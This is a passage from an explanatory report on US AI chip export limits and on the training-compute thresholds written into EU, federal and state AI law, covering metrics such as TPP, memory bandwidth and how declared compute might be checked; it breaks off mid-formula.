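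*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts about 790,000 A800s and H800s obtained by Chinese companies. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the government blocked it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models mostly on H800 and H20 chips. Its engineers made up for the slower links between chips by scheduling the work so that the chips kept calculating while data moved between them.

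### Speed per square millimetre

In October 2023 the government dropped the test of connection speed and added one called performance density. As Baker McKenzie, a law firm, explained, both changes were meant to stop buyers from using a larger number of smaller chips in place of one restricted chip. The new measure is

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

and it counts only area made with modern manufacturing processes. A hypothetical chip of 100 square millimetres, built to the H100's density of 19.4, would have a TPP of 1,940. That is well under 4,800, but eight of them would nearly equal an H100.

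A data centre chip now needed a licence if it met any of these conditions:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more
- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

For chips in the last two groups, an exporter could notify the government in advance instead of applying for a full licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it widened the controls because chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", according to Export Compliance Daily. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also extended the licence requirement to many other countries, because the bureau feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China.

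The A800 and H800 now needed licences. Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Its area is 814 square millimetres, the same as the H100's, so its density is 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold. Nvidia made it by switching off most of the H100's arithmetic units, which lowers the density because the disabled units still count towards the area.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
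|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

Nvidia restored full-speed links between chips in the H20 because the export limits no longer covered link speed. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100; the limits had never covered memory speed.

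### Why the H20 is good at running models

IFP found that the H20 is about 20% faster than the H100 at inference, although its TPP is less than a sixth as high. The H20 is faster because it has higher memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory.

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all of the model's active parameters from memory. Take a model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers, which fills 70 gigabytes. For one user, the times per token at peak speeds are:

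- H100: 20.9 milliseconds to read the parameters and 0.07 to do the arithmetic
- H20: 17.5 milliseconds to read the parameters and 0.47 to do the arithmetic

The H20 produces about 57 tokens per second and the H100 about 48, a difference of 20%. The arithmetic units of both chips are idle nearly all the time, so the H100's extra units don't make it faster.

The H20's advantage shrinks and then reverses as a chip serves more users at once, because the chip can read the parameters once and use them for every user's next token. By the same figures, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users for an H20 and about 300 for an H100. A busy service with short conversations would therefore do far better with H100s. Long conversations favour the H20 again, because the chip keeps a separate record of each conversation, must reread it for every new token, and cannot share that reading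 among users.

The H20 therefore beats the H100 only at some kinds of work. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) estimates that the H20 is six times less powerful than the H200, which is also true only for some kinds of work. The estimate is close to the ratio of their TPPs, 6.7, but the H200's memory is only 1.2 times as fast as the H20's.

When officials wrote the 2023 rule, inference mattered mainly for serving customers. It has since become a large part of reinforcement learning, so a chip that is poorly suited to pretraining can still help build a leading model.

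### Memory bandwidth enters the rules

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip with similar memory or connection speeds. The exact thresholds became public when Intel passed them on to its Chinese customers. A chip needed a licence if it had memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB/s, input and output bandwidth of at least 1,100 GB/s, or at least 1,700 GB/s for the two together. The H20's memory bandwidth is nearly three times the 1,400 GB/s threshold.

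The government said it was concerned that buyers would build supercomputers. A separate rule already barred unlicensed chips from any Chinese machine capable of 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a large house. IFP calculated that roughly 2,700 H20s would reach that level. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion, and would have needed to spread them across some 500 data centres to stay within the law.

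IFP also described the order as over six times the size of Colossus, then the largest computing cluster in the world. That ratio fits a count of chips, since Colossus had about 200,000. Measured by TPP, 1.3 million H20s equal about 194,000 H100s, so the order would be roughly the same size as Colossus. IFP's ratio is more accurate for inference that is limited by memory.

About three months after the halt, the Trump administration told Nvidia it could resume H20 sales, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025).

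IFP had proposed making memory bandwidth a permanent part of the chip limits. In January 2026 the government included it in a published rule, but that rule loosened the controls. Officials now review export applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s (Federal Register, 2026). The H200 qualifies easily. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s.

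Officials had again set a limit just above a particular product, as they had in 2002 with the 190,000 MTOPS server. They justified it by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, but did not explain what a Chinese developer could train with chips at that level. GAO had criticized the same kind of omission in its reports on MTOPS.

The other conditions deal with supply and users more than with speed:

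- The total TPP of a product sent to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers.
- Exports may not delay American orders.
- The buyer may not be a military user or give one remote access.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of every shipment.

The last condition also brings the chips into the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff on them. Tang and Tran doubted that anyone could verify the conditions on use once the chips were in China. They cited an estimate that the cap of half of American sales would allow just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make that year.

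In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China had so far been minimal, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China was holding back the imports. Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China admitted the first deliveries for ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland.

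Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family to China in the third quarter of its financial year and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At $25,000 or more per chip, that is fewer than 100,000 chips. The metric determined which chips Nvidia could apply to sell, but Chinese import policy had more influence on how many it sold.

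### Renting chips from abroad

A Chinese company can rent time on a restricted chip in another country instead of importing one. The bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200. It also quotes a lawyer who thinks some of this training took place in data centres outside China.

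A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to treat remote access consistently with physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American-owned buyers.

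The limit is still set in TPP, but it now applies to a collection of chips, which MTOPS never measured well. Twelve million TPP equals 758 H100s, or 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of peak speed, a data centre of that size would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days and just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 in a year. The limit is therefore low enough to matter to a company that wants to train a large model in one place.

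The same company could rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres. Experts cited by Tang and Tran warn that if a developer can split a job across ten clusters, regulators may have to set the limit ten times lower to catch it. They would then be monitoring many ordinary customers, including university researchers and start-ups.

The November rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The Diffusion Rule would have capped the total TPP that most countries could each import over three years at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s.

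TPP is harder to apply at the factory. Foundries make chips to other companies' designs and may not know how fast a finished chip will be or who will receive it. IFP reports that Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. Since early 2025 the United States has therefore presumed that any advanced processor made for an unapproved designer is above the limit. One way to overcome the presumption has been to show that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, because a manufacturer can check the transistor count more easily than TPP. The November rule narrows the options for overcoming the presumption.

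### Larger figures without more work

Peak speeds have risen faster than the amount of useful work chips can do. Nvidia advertises the H100 at almost 4,000 trillion operations per second, nearly 13 times the A100's 312 trillion. But the H100 does the same 16-bit work only 3.2 times faster. Switching to 8-bit numbers doubles the figure, and a feature called sparsity doubles it again.

Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's chips can do this when at least two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero, and the advertised figure assumes that they always are. Developers must prepare a model specially to meet that condition, and usually don't. The definition of TPP excludes sparsity, so the H100's rating is 15,832 rather than twice that.

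Comparisons outside the law are not always as careful about the type of operation counted. CSIS credited five American AI companies with the equivalent of 2.21 million H100 chips at the end of 2024. It counted each at 4 quadrillion operations per second, which gave the companies about 30 times the computing power that China planned for a national network by 2025. But 4 quadrillion is the H100's speed for 8-bit numbers with sparsity. At its ordinary 16-bit speed, the American total is a quarter as large and the ratio drops to about seven. The right ratio depends on the type of operation the Chinese target counts, which CSIS does not specify.

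TPP works less well for new number formats than for sparsity. It multiplies speed by the numbers' length in bits, which cancels the gain from shorter numbers only if speed exactly doubles when length halves. On Nvidia's newest chips, it no longer does. In its fastest version, the B300 performs 5,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the same as the B200 before it, but 15,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, compared with the B200's 10,000 trillion.

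B200: 10,000 × 4 = 40,000
B300: 15,000 × 4 = 60,000

The B300's TPP is thus 50% higher, though it is no faster at 8-bit or 16-bit work. A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, which is often enough for running a finished model, but most training still needs longer numbers for at least some steps. A data centre of 200 B300s would reach the 12 million limit while performing only two thirds as many 16-bit operations as one that reached it with H100s, so the metric is too strict here. The higher rating will become accurate if developers learn to do most of their training in 4 bits.

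### Gaming cards reach the limit

Ordinary hardware repeatedly overtook the MTOPS limits. The closest equivalent to that hardware for AI is a gaming graphics card, which does much the same kind of arithmetic as a data centre chip and sells for a small fraction of the price. Nvidia's RTX 4090 went on sale for $1,599 in October 2022, the month of the first AI chip limit, and its TPP was already above 4,800.

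| Card | Year | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 2020 | 2,272 | 936 |
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | 5,285 | 1,008 |
| RTX 4090 D (for China) | 2023 | 4,708 | 1,008 |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | 6,704 | 1,792 |
| RTX 5090 D (for China) | 2025 | 4,750 | 1,792 |
| RTX 5090 D V2 (for China) | 2025 | 4,750 | 1,344 |

Gaming cards fell outside the 2022 rule because their connections were slower. In 2023, when officials dropped the connection-speed test, they exempted chips not meant for data centres as long as their TPP was below 4,800. For faster cards, they created an exception that let exporters ship after notifying the government, as Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains. Nvidia nevertheless made a slower 4090 for China that fell just below the limit, and later did the same with the 5090. After the government began to restrict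 memory bandwidth in April 2025, Nvidia replaced the China version of the 5090, the 5090 D, with one that had a bandwidth of 1,344 GB/s, just under the 1,400 GB/s limit.

The exemption depends on how a company markets a chip. The RTX 4080 has a TPP of about 3,100 and a density of about 8. Nvidia can sell it to gamers in China without a licence, but would need one to sell the same chip there as a data centre product.

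Three 4090s have the same combined rating as an H100 and cost less than a fifth as much, but they are much weaker for training. The 4090's rating comes from its 8-bit speed. Developers who train with 16-bit numbers usually have the chip add up the results in 32 bits to limit rounding errors, and Nvidia built the 4090 to do this at half speed. An H100 does that work as fast as six 4090s. The 4090 also has only 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and it exchanges data with other cards at about 64 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100.

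Commodity hardware has caught up with the limit, but it is falling further behind the best AI chips. The top gaming card's TPP tripled between 2020 and 2025, while the top data centre chip's rose twelvefold, or eightfold without the 4-bit figures. But a chip limit set at this level cannot stop anyone from running small models that fit on one card.

### Is this the 1990s again?

James Lewis, a former State and Commerce Department official, expects the chip limits to fail in the same way as the MTOPS limits. In *H200*, he gives three reasons why the MTOPS limits failed: buyers could combine uncontrolled chips, steady progress in hardware meant that officials had to keep revising the threshold, and the restrictions encouraged China to build its own chip industry.

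He is right about combining chips, and the point applies more to AI than to most of the work that worried officials in the 1990s, because developers always divide the training of a large model among many chips. A limit on single chips therefore mostly raises the price. It takes 6.7 H20s to match an H100's arithmetic. At about $12,300 each, the price implied by the 2025 order, they would cost $82,000, roughly three times what an H100 then sold for. The buyer also needs more electricity, buildings and network equipment. The compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three per year on even the lowest estimate, so a threefold cost would delay a developer by about a year at most, provided it could get enough chips.

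The argument about progress fits this limit less well. Officials repeatedly had to raise the MTOPS limit, but they have kept the 4,800 limit unchanged since 2022, and it still separates the chips leading developers want from nearly all chips that people buy for other purposes. A fixed limit becomes stricter relative to the best chips each year. The pressure to raise it has come from companies and politicians who want to sell chips above it to China, and in 2026 they largely succeeded with the H200.

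Tang and Tran report that China kept promoting domestic chips after the US relaxed its controls, in some cases by letting companies buy foreign chips only if they also bought Chinese ones. This supports Lewis's view that China will build its own chip industry. It also undermines his proposal to win the Chinese market with American products, because China turned away most of the H200s.

Other critics focus on software. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls rest on an outdated, hardware-centred view of AI, and points to DeepSeek, which built a competitive model cheaply with more efficient methods. But a developer with ten times as many chips can use efficient methods too. DeepSeek's chief executive, quoted by IFP, has said that the company's problem was the ban on chips, never money.

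The strongest argument for the limits is that they reduce how many AI chips China can get. CSIS estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million, most of them slower. China could still gather enough in one place to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips, and perhaps the next few sizes up. But CSIS expected a single leading model to need millions of chips by 2030, and at that scale China's smuggled, slowed-down and domestic chips combined would no longer be enough.

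If this is right, the limits will matter more over time, even if every chip rule has a loophole. That depends on whether the largest training runs keep growing that fast and whether the most dangerous abilities require them. McCandlish's remark that people overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models is a reason for doubt. A country that cannot afford the largest run may still be able to afford one large enough to produce a dangerous model.

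## Training thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations in law

Since 2023, governments have also attached legal duties to training particular models, whatever machines the developer uses. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A US executive order set a threshold of 10^26 from October 2023 until January 2025, and California and New York have since written 10^26 into state law. These rules require developers to notify officials, test their models or publish information about them, but don't forbid training above the threshold.

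Counting the operations in a training run avoids two problems that gradually made the export limits of the 1990s ineffective. Buyers got around a limit on single machines by linking many small ones, but a training run takes the same number of operations on a thousand slow chips as on a hundred fast ones. Faster chips make each operation cheaper, so more developers can reach the threshold, but 10^25 operations by a given method still produce about the same model. Better methods do weaken the threshold, because they can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations.

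### The American order of 2023

President Biden's order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to describe current and planned training, state who held the model's parameters, explain how the parameters were protected from theft, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm.

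The order also required anyone with a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre to report its location and total computing power. At 40% of its peak speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about a month. According to Erben and colleagues, xAI's site in Memphis became the first to reach 100,000 H100 chips, in July 2024. That site was about 1% below the threshold at the chips' 16-bit speed but at nearly twice the threshold at their 8-bit speed, and the reporting rule did not specify which speed to use.

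The rule also didn't specify which stages of training counted toward 10^26 operations, or how it applied when one company fine-tuned another's model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples). The Secretary of Commerce could settle such details and replace the numbers after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, which made the threshold easy to update. But the threshold was set by executive order, and President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

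Trump's June 2026 order encourages companies to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before release and rules out any licensing requirement, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In the same week, two House members released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would require audits, transparency reports and incident reports from developers of the most advanced models, according to the accounting firm EY. Congress has not yet enacted a training threshold.

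### A presumption in Europe

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is subject to stricter rules if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training with more than 10^25 operations creates a presumption that they do. The developer can contest the outcome, but it has to show that its model poses no systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold under the same rules because of its capabilities or impact.

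Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure from theft. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer has a rough idea that it will cross the threshold three to twelve months before training, when it plans its computing infrastructure, and is nearly certain in the last days or weeks before training, when it commits the chips. They suggest a first notice when the chips are committed, followed by fuller ones when training ends and when the model is final. A developer contesting the presumption at the first notice has no trained model to test, so it can only compare its design with older models.

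Under Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, training computation includes all computation for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities" of the model before release, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that fine-tunes another company's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold for modifying it would be about 1.3 × 10^25. Very few companies would use that much, although much smaller modifications can remove a model's safeguards.

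The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep the figure in line with technological developments but sets no schedule or formula.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (text reproduced in the AGORA archive's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law addresses the risk of a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. This could happen if a model gives expert help with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

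Any developer above the threshold must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

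California's count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. On its own, this rule could make a start-up a frontier developer for fine-tuning a large model that another company had released. The definition of a developer seems to prevent this, because the start-up must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, addressed the problem with a separate threshold for fine-tuning. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that a large model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have counted as a new model, and one fine-tuned with less as a derivative of the old one.

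New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers must publish safety protocols. Governor Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended version, which closely follows California's law, in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

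The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it also covered smaller models trained to imitate such a model, if their own computing cost more than $5 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version conforms to California's definition, which mentions neither cost nor imitation.

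The cost test would have raised the effective compute threshold over time. Erben and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million. At that price, 10^26 operations cost $70 million, and a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 to reach $100 million. They also cite a finding that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as many operations each year as the year before, so the effective threshold would have passed 2.5 × 10^26 within two years without any decision by New York's legislators.

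New York and California both write the threshold into statute. New York's legislature has rewritten its definition once. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and the legislature decides. The department's recommendations must also align with any definition that Congress or a federal agency adopts, as far as that fits the state law's purposes.

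### Which operations count

These laws leave considerable room for dispute over the total number of training operations. Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation only if it directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state.

Under this rule, failed runs do not count. A developer may try several designs and discard most of them, and Erben and colleagues compare what it learns from them to general research. But the hardware formula includes these runs unless the developer keeps separate records, so two honest people can report different totals for the same data centre.

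Synthetic data is text that one model writes for another to learn from. Recital 111 includes the computation that goes into generating it. Erben and colleagues recommend excluding it if other developers could reuse the data, because it then resembles an ordinary dataset. Counting it also raises the question of what to do with rejected text. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters writes until the developer has a trillion tokens worth keeping. At two operations per parameter per token, the writing takes:

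- 1.4 × 10^23 operations if the developer keeps everything
- 1.4 × 10^24 if it keeps one token in ten
- 1.4 × 10^25 if it keeps one in a hundred

Training another 70-billion-parameter model on the trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^23 operations in every case. A strict filter could push that model's total over the EU threshold, while a developer who bought the same text from a supplier might count none of the operations used to generate it.

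Reinforcement learning also involves generating material, but Erben and colleagues would count the operations this takes, because the model's attempts depend on what it has learned so far. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and learning from it took about 10^11. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the operations.

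Heim and Koessler preferred to count pretraining alone, because scaling laws describe pretraining and developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. The choice now affects who falls under the law. A model pretrained with 9 × 10^25 operations is below California's threshold if only pretraining counts. If reinforcement learning and other later stages made up 20% of the total, as in the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

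Low-precision arithmetic is simpler to count, at least in principle. Export rules give less weight to operations on shorter numbers, but Erben and colleagues would count every operation equally, since models trained with the same number of operations at 16 and 32 bits perform almost equally well. Their treatment of an experimental design called BitNet is less convincing. BitNet replaces most multiplications with simple additions, and they suggest that the usual 6 operations per parameter per token might drop to 0.16. They derived that figure from the energy the chips use, but an addition is still one operation even though it uses less energy than a multiplication.

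The type of arithmetic BitNet uses also matters legally, because California counts "integer or floating-point operations", whereas the EU counts only floating-point ones. On a literal reading, a developer that did most of its training with integer operations would owe duties in California but none under the European presumption.

### Checking a declared figure

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that authorities in the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures companies report, with no independent technical way to check them. Erben and colleagues describe what an authority could do.

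The easiest check is to compare several estimates. The AI Act already lets the Commission demand documents on a model's design, training time and energy use. The Commission could ask for the total number of operations calculated by both the hardware and the parameter formulas, and take the geometric mean of the two. It could then derive a third estimate from electricity use. At 40% of peak speed, 10^25 operations take about 7 million hours of H100 time. At 700 watts per chip, that uses roughly 5 gigawatt-hours before cooling.

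Erben and colleagues would treat estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten as evidence of false reporting. That margin is generous, since the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds are only a factor of ten apart. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so the authority cannot be very strict. The developer also supplies all the inputs, so it can pass the check by inventing consistent numbers.

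Cloud companies can provide data for checking a developer's declared figure, since their billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold, and its cloud company reports 8,000 H100s for 100 days. Those chips could have performed at most 6.9 × 10^25 operations in that time. The declared figure would mean that they ran at 13% of peak, when 20% to 60% is usual. This does not prove the declaration false, since the developer may have spent part of the time on failed runs or on serving customers, but the authority can ask how the chips were used.

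This check also has gaps. The Commission has little power to demand records from data centres outside Europe, which make up about three quarters of the total. Some developers own their data centres, and others could split a training run among several cloud companies.

A developer might also fail to declare a model at all. To find such cases, Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must, and mapping big clusters using public announcements, chip sales, satellite images and power use. They also suggest protecting employees who report violations, which EU law already does to some extent.

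Another proposal is to use a scaling law to infer a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. A model that did much better than its declared compute would predict might have used more than its developer declared. But the developer could equally have used better methods, and a compute threshold tends to miss models made that way. If the authority trusts the scores enough to accuse a developer of lying, it could use them directly to decide which models need scrutiny.

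The most direct check would be a counter on the chip that records floating-point operations. Nvidia's H100 already has one, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but Nvidia designed it for debugging, and the chip's owner could tamper with it. The same paper cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

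### Why count training compute at all?

Heim and Koessler defend training compute thresholds mainly because a developer can estimate compute before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model or count its users. They want the threshold to show officials what is coming and to make companies spend money on understanding their own models. They would allow precautions based on compute alone, provided the developer can drop them if closer study shows they are unnecessary.

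They also value the link between compute and cost. A university laboratory is unlikely to spend $7 million on one training run, and a company that does can afford some administrative work. This advantage is temporary if the threshold stays fixed, because at the rate of price decline that Erben and colleagues cite, 10^25 operations would cost about $1 million within seven years.

The best-known critic is Sara Hooker, who led the research lab at Cohere, which develops language models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which draws on her essay, mainly objects that ability depends on data quality, fine-tuning and new designs as well as training compute, and that small models often beat large ones. For example, Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

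Parameter counts overstate the difference in compute between the two models, because Meta trained the smaller one on far more text. By the parameter formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and Llama about 7 × 10^23. Llama, the better model, still used only about a fifth as much compute, so the example holds.

Erben and colleagues reply that the European Commission can designate a capable model that falls below the threshold. This is a good answer in Europe, if the Commission notices the model, but California's SB 53 contains no such power. The California legislators acknowledged in the law's opening findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation.

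Cohere also argues that a model's ability does not determine its risk, just as the same wattage is harmless in a refrigerator and deadly in a loose wire. A model that searches historical records is less worrying than a similar one that summarises hospital notes. Heim and Koessler agree, and reply that most AI rules should not depend on training compute. The AI Act, for instance, regulates high-risk uses separately. Such rules cover the hospital model, but they work less well for a model that can help anyone plan an attack, because a criminal will not follow rules about approved uses.

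Hooker also objects that nobody has given a scientific reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26. Erben and colleagues largely concede this, and propose setting the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In 2025 they recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 would cover too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk. In *Explaining frontier model*, Rijo (2026) reports that 33 models were at or above 10^25 by June 2025, and far fewer were above 10^26.

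A year before that count, Cohere had complained that hardly any models reached the thresholds, and that regulators would therefore overlook present harms such as bias and false information. Both complaints were reasonable when made, which shows how quickly the number of models above a fixed threshold can change. But a threshold chosen to suit a regulator's staff has the same weakness as the 190,000 MTOPS limit of 2002. It reflects what officials can manage, so they still have to find out whether the models below it are safe.

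Another worry is that developers will use better methods to stay just under the threshold. Heim and Koessler answer that efficiency improvements are gradual progress and not really evasion. This is fair to the developers, but a regulator has the same problem whatever their motives, since the capable model is still below the threshold.

### What moving the number can fix

Officials could largely address the objections that a fixed threshold goes out of date and that its original level was arbitrary by adjusting it regularly. If all developers used equally good methods at any given time and improved together, officials could lower the threshold each year to match, and it would keep marking roughly the same level of ability. They could also replace vague counting rules with clearer ones.

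Even so, lowering the threshold would bring in old models that took a lot of compute for what they can do. Erben and colleagues mention adding a cut-off date to exclude them, though this would complicate the law. They are also wary of tying the threshold to the largest known training run, because leading companies could influence it by choosing what to disclose. Cohere would instead select the models that score highest on regularly updated benchmarks. That would track ability more closely, but the scores are available only after training, so regulators would lose the early warning that Heim and Koessler want.

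Other objections apply to any compute threshold because they concern differences between models of the same date. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other cheap improvements after pretraining can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations and then improved could therefore match an unimproved model trained with 10^25 or more. A threshold between the two would treat them differently despite their similar ability. Specialisation, harmful training data and the way people use a model also make training compute a less reliable guide to capability.

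Erben and colleagues write that compute thresholds would no longer work as a preventive tool, and that lowering them would not help, if developers stopped training larger base models and instead improved existing ones with later training that uses little compute. In 2025 they saw no sign of this shift, since training runs were still growing quickly. They worried more that methods might improve faster than runs grew.

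California will be the first to take up the question on a fixed date. Its Department of Technology must give the legislature recommendations on the definition by 1 January 2027. According to the text in AGORA, the department must consider whether the definition is simple, whether outsiders can verify it, and whether developers can tell before training if it covers them. Training compute does well on all three criteria, but the list does not include how many dangerous models the definition misses.

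## How fast the compute needed for a given ability falls

To keep a compute threshold tied to the same level of ability, a regulator has to lower it as methods improve, and so needs to know how quickly they improve. For language models, estimates of how much the compute needed for a given ability falls each year range from twofold to sixtyfold. The 10^26 threshold would keep most of its meaning for a couple of years at the slow end of that range, but would be out of date within months at the fast end.

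### Three measurements

Researchers express algorithmic efficiency as a ratio. If an old method needs 10^22 operations to reach some test score and a new one needs 10^21, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of ten. "Method" covers the model's design, the training procedure and usually the data.

The first well-known measurement came from image recognition. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, the 2012 program that set off the modern boom in neural networks. They found that the requirement fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, as reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). That is about 1.7-fold a year.

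The compute needed for a given ability fell faster for language models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected over 200 results from 2012 to 2023, each recording how well a model predicted one of two standard collections of text. They fitted a scaling law that accounted for improvements in methods over time, and found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months (plausible range 5 to 14 months), a 2.8-fold fall per year (range 1.8 to 5.3). Over the same period, growth in compute contributed more to the improvement than better methods did.

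Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because predicting text is only part of what current models do. Benchmarks cover more, but models soon answer nearly everything on a benchmark correctly, which makes it useless for comparisons over many years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using the formula

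score = S(slope × (ability − difficulty))

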